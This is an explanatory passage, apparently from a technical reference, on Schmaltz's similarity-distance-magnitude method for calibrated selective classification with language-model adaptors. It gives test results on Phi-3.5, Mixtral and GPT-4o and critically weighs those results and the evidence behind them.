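"Similarity" is the matching run $q$, which can now exceed 25. "Distance" is $d$, redefined to lie between 0 and 1. It is roughly the share of held-out examples that are further from their nearest training example than the input is from its own, so a higher $d$ means a closer match. "Magnitude" is the ordinary class score $z_c$.

The ordinary softmax uses $e$ in place of $2+q$ and has $d=1$. The formula is in effect temperature scaling with a different temperature, $1/(d\ln(2+q))$, for each input. Like temperature scaling, it doesn't change the label, except that all classes tie if $d=0$.

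The photograph at the beginning of this reference had scores of 4.0 for cat, 1.1 for lynx and 0 for dog, and a softmax probability of 0.93 for "cat". The new formula gives:

| Matching run $q$ | $d$ | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.84 |
| 25 | 0.1 | 0.61 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.39 |
| Any | 0 | 0.33 |

Unlike a plain vote share, this number depends on how close the nearest neighbour is. The formula alone doesn't make it match observed frequencies, so Schmaltz adds a selection rule. The rule searches the held-out data for the shortest confidence-adjusted run beyond which at least 95% of the examples in each class have a probability of 0.95 or more for their true label. The system accepts only predictions that pass both this threshold and a minimum probability for their class.

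The thresholds were high. With the language model Phi-3.5, a prediction about a film review needed at least 53 matching neighbours in a row, and one about a factual statement needed 95. A reader could still treat the first five as an explanation, but they would not be enough to justify the stated confidence.

### Tests on language models

Schmaltz tested the method on two open language models, Phi-3.5 and Mixtral 8x7B. Schmaltz kept their weights fixed and trained a small added network, called an adaptor, to classify from their last-layer activations. The neighbours therefore concern the adaptor's prediction, which can differ from the language model's own answer.

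The tests used 1,583 film reviews, 4,750 tweets and 245 factual statements. The tweets were again unlike the training data, and so were the statements, because a language model had written them while the training statements came from templates. With a target of 95%, the results for Phi-3.5 were:

| Basis for accepting a prediction | Reviews: accepted, accuracy | Tweets: accepted, accuracy | Statements: accepted, accuracy |
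|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5's own answer, temperature-scaled | 90%, 95% | 79%, 84% | 76%, 88% |
| Ordinary adaptor, softmax | 84%, 99% | 9%, 85% | 41%, 87% |
| New adaptor, distance only | 54%, 99% | under 1%, 100% | 3%, 100% |
| New adaptor, full selection rule | 68%, 99% | 1%, 100% | 12%, 100% |

The full rule met its target on all three datasets, but it left 99% of the tweets and 88% of the statements unanswered. It answered about 29 statements, and a method that is right only 90% of the time would get all 29 right about once in twenty attempts.

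The row for distance alone shows that distance was enough to reject nearly all the tweets. Adding the run let the system accept more of the familiar reviews, so the run seems to reduce needless rejections more than it improves safety.

One competitor, a Bayesian version of the last layer, also did fairly well. It accepted about 7% of the tweets, several times as many as the full rule, and was 94% accurate on them, just short of the target.

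Some of the rejections were unnecessary. When Schmaltz shuffled the words in each film review, the rule rejected almost all of the shuffled reviews. The ordinary adaptor accepted about a quarter of them and was right 97% of the time, presumably because words like "excellent" and "awful" are informative in any order.

Small changes in the settings could also greatly change how many texts the rule accepted. With Mixtral, the rule accepted none of the factual statements at a target of 95%, because the search found no threshold that worked. At 94%, it accepted 19% of them and was right on 96% of those. In the earlier, more elaborate version, the standard setting rejected every tweet. A looser setting, which adds the estimated sampling error where the standard one subtracts it, accepted 35% of the tweets, labelled all of those positive and was right on 82% of them.

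Nearly all of this evidence comes from Schmaltz, who wrote or co-wrote every paper in this line of work. Schmaltz is at Reexpress AI, and some of the first tests used the company's own models as their base. Tests by another group would be stronger evidence, and Schmaltz has published the code needed to run them. All the language models tested date from 2024 or earlier. The tests also cover only predictions with a stated confidence of at least 95%, so they don't show whether predictions made with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

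### When the neighbours have nothing to do with the subject

Schmaltz also applied the method to GPT-4o, whose embeddings users can't access. The test used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard exam-style benchmark, and MMLU-Pro, its harder successor. GPT-4o correctly answered 83% of the MMLU questions and 65% of the MMLU-Pro questions.

| Basis for accepting an answer | MMLU: accepted, accuracy | MMLU-Pro: accepted, accuracy |
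|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer letter | 74%, 92% | 51%, 87% |
| Confidence stated in words or figures | 35%, 95% | 16%, 86% |
| Similarity, distance and magnitude | 38%, 96% | 22%, 96% |

This is the method's best result under a change of data, because it kept its accuracy on the harder questions and still accepted more than a fifth of them. The prediction differed from the official answer on five of the accepted computer science questions. Schmaltz examined these and concluded that the official answer was wrong for four of them and that the fifth question was arguably ambiguous.

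The adaptor received only seven numbers per question. Three were average token probabilities from GPT-4o's response, and the other four recorded its chosen letter and stated confidence. The nearest training examples are therefore questions that GPT-4o answered with the same letter and similar confidence. A chemistry question could have neighbours about law and history. Such neighbours can help estimate whether the answer is right, but they don't give a reader any reason to believe it.
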